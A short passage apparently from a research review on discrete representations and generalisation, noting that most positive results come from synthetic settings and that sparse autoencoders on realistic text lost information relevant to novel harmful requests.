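Nearly all the positive results come from synthetic scenes, games or artificial arithmetic, where the designers built the world from separate objects and values. One exception is Liu and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, where the test images differed in resolution from the training images. Discrete messages improved results only moderately, mostly on images that differed greatly from the training data.

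When Smith and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on realistic text, the autoencoders lost information that mattered mainly for new kinds of harmful request. Their features had continuous strengths rather than discrete values, but a codebook could have the same weakness because it also learns from the training data which differences to keep.
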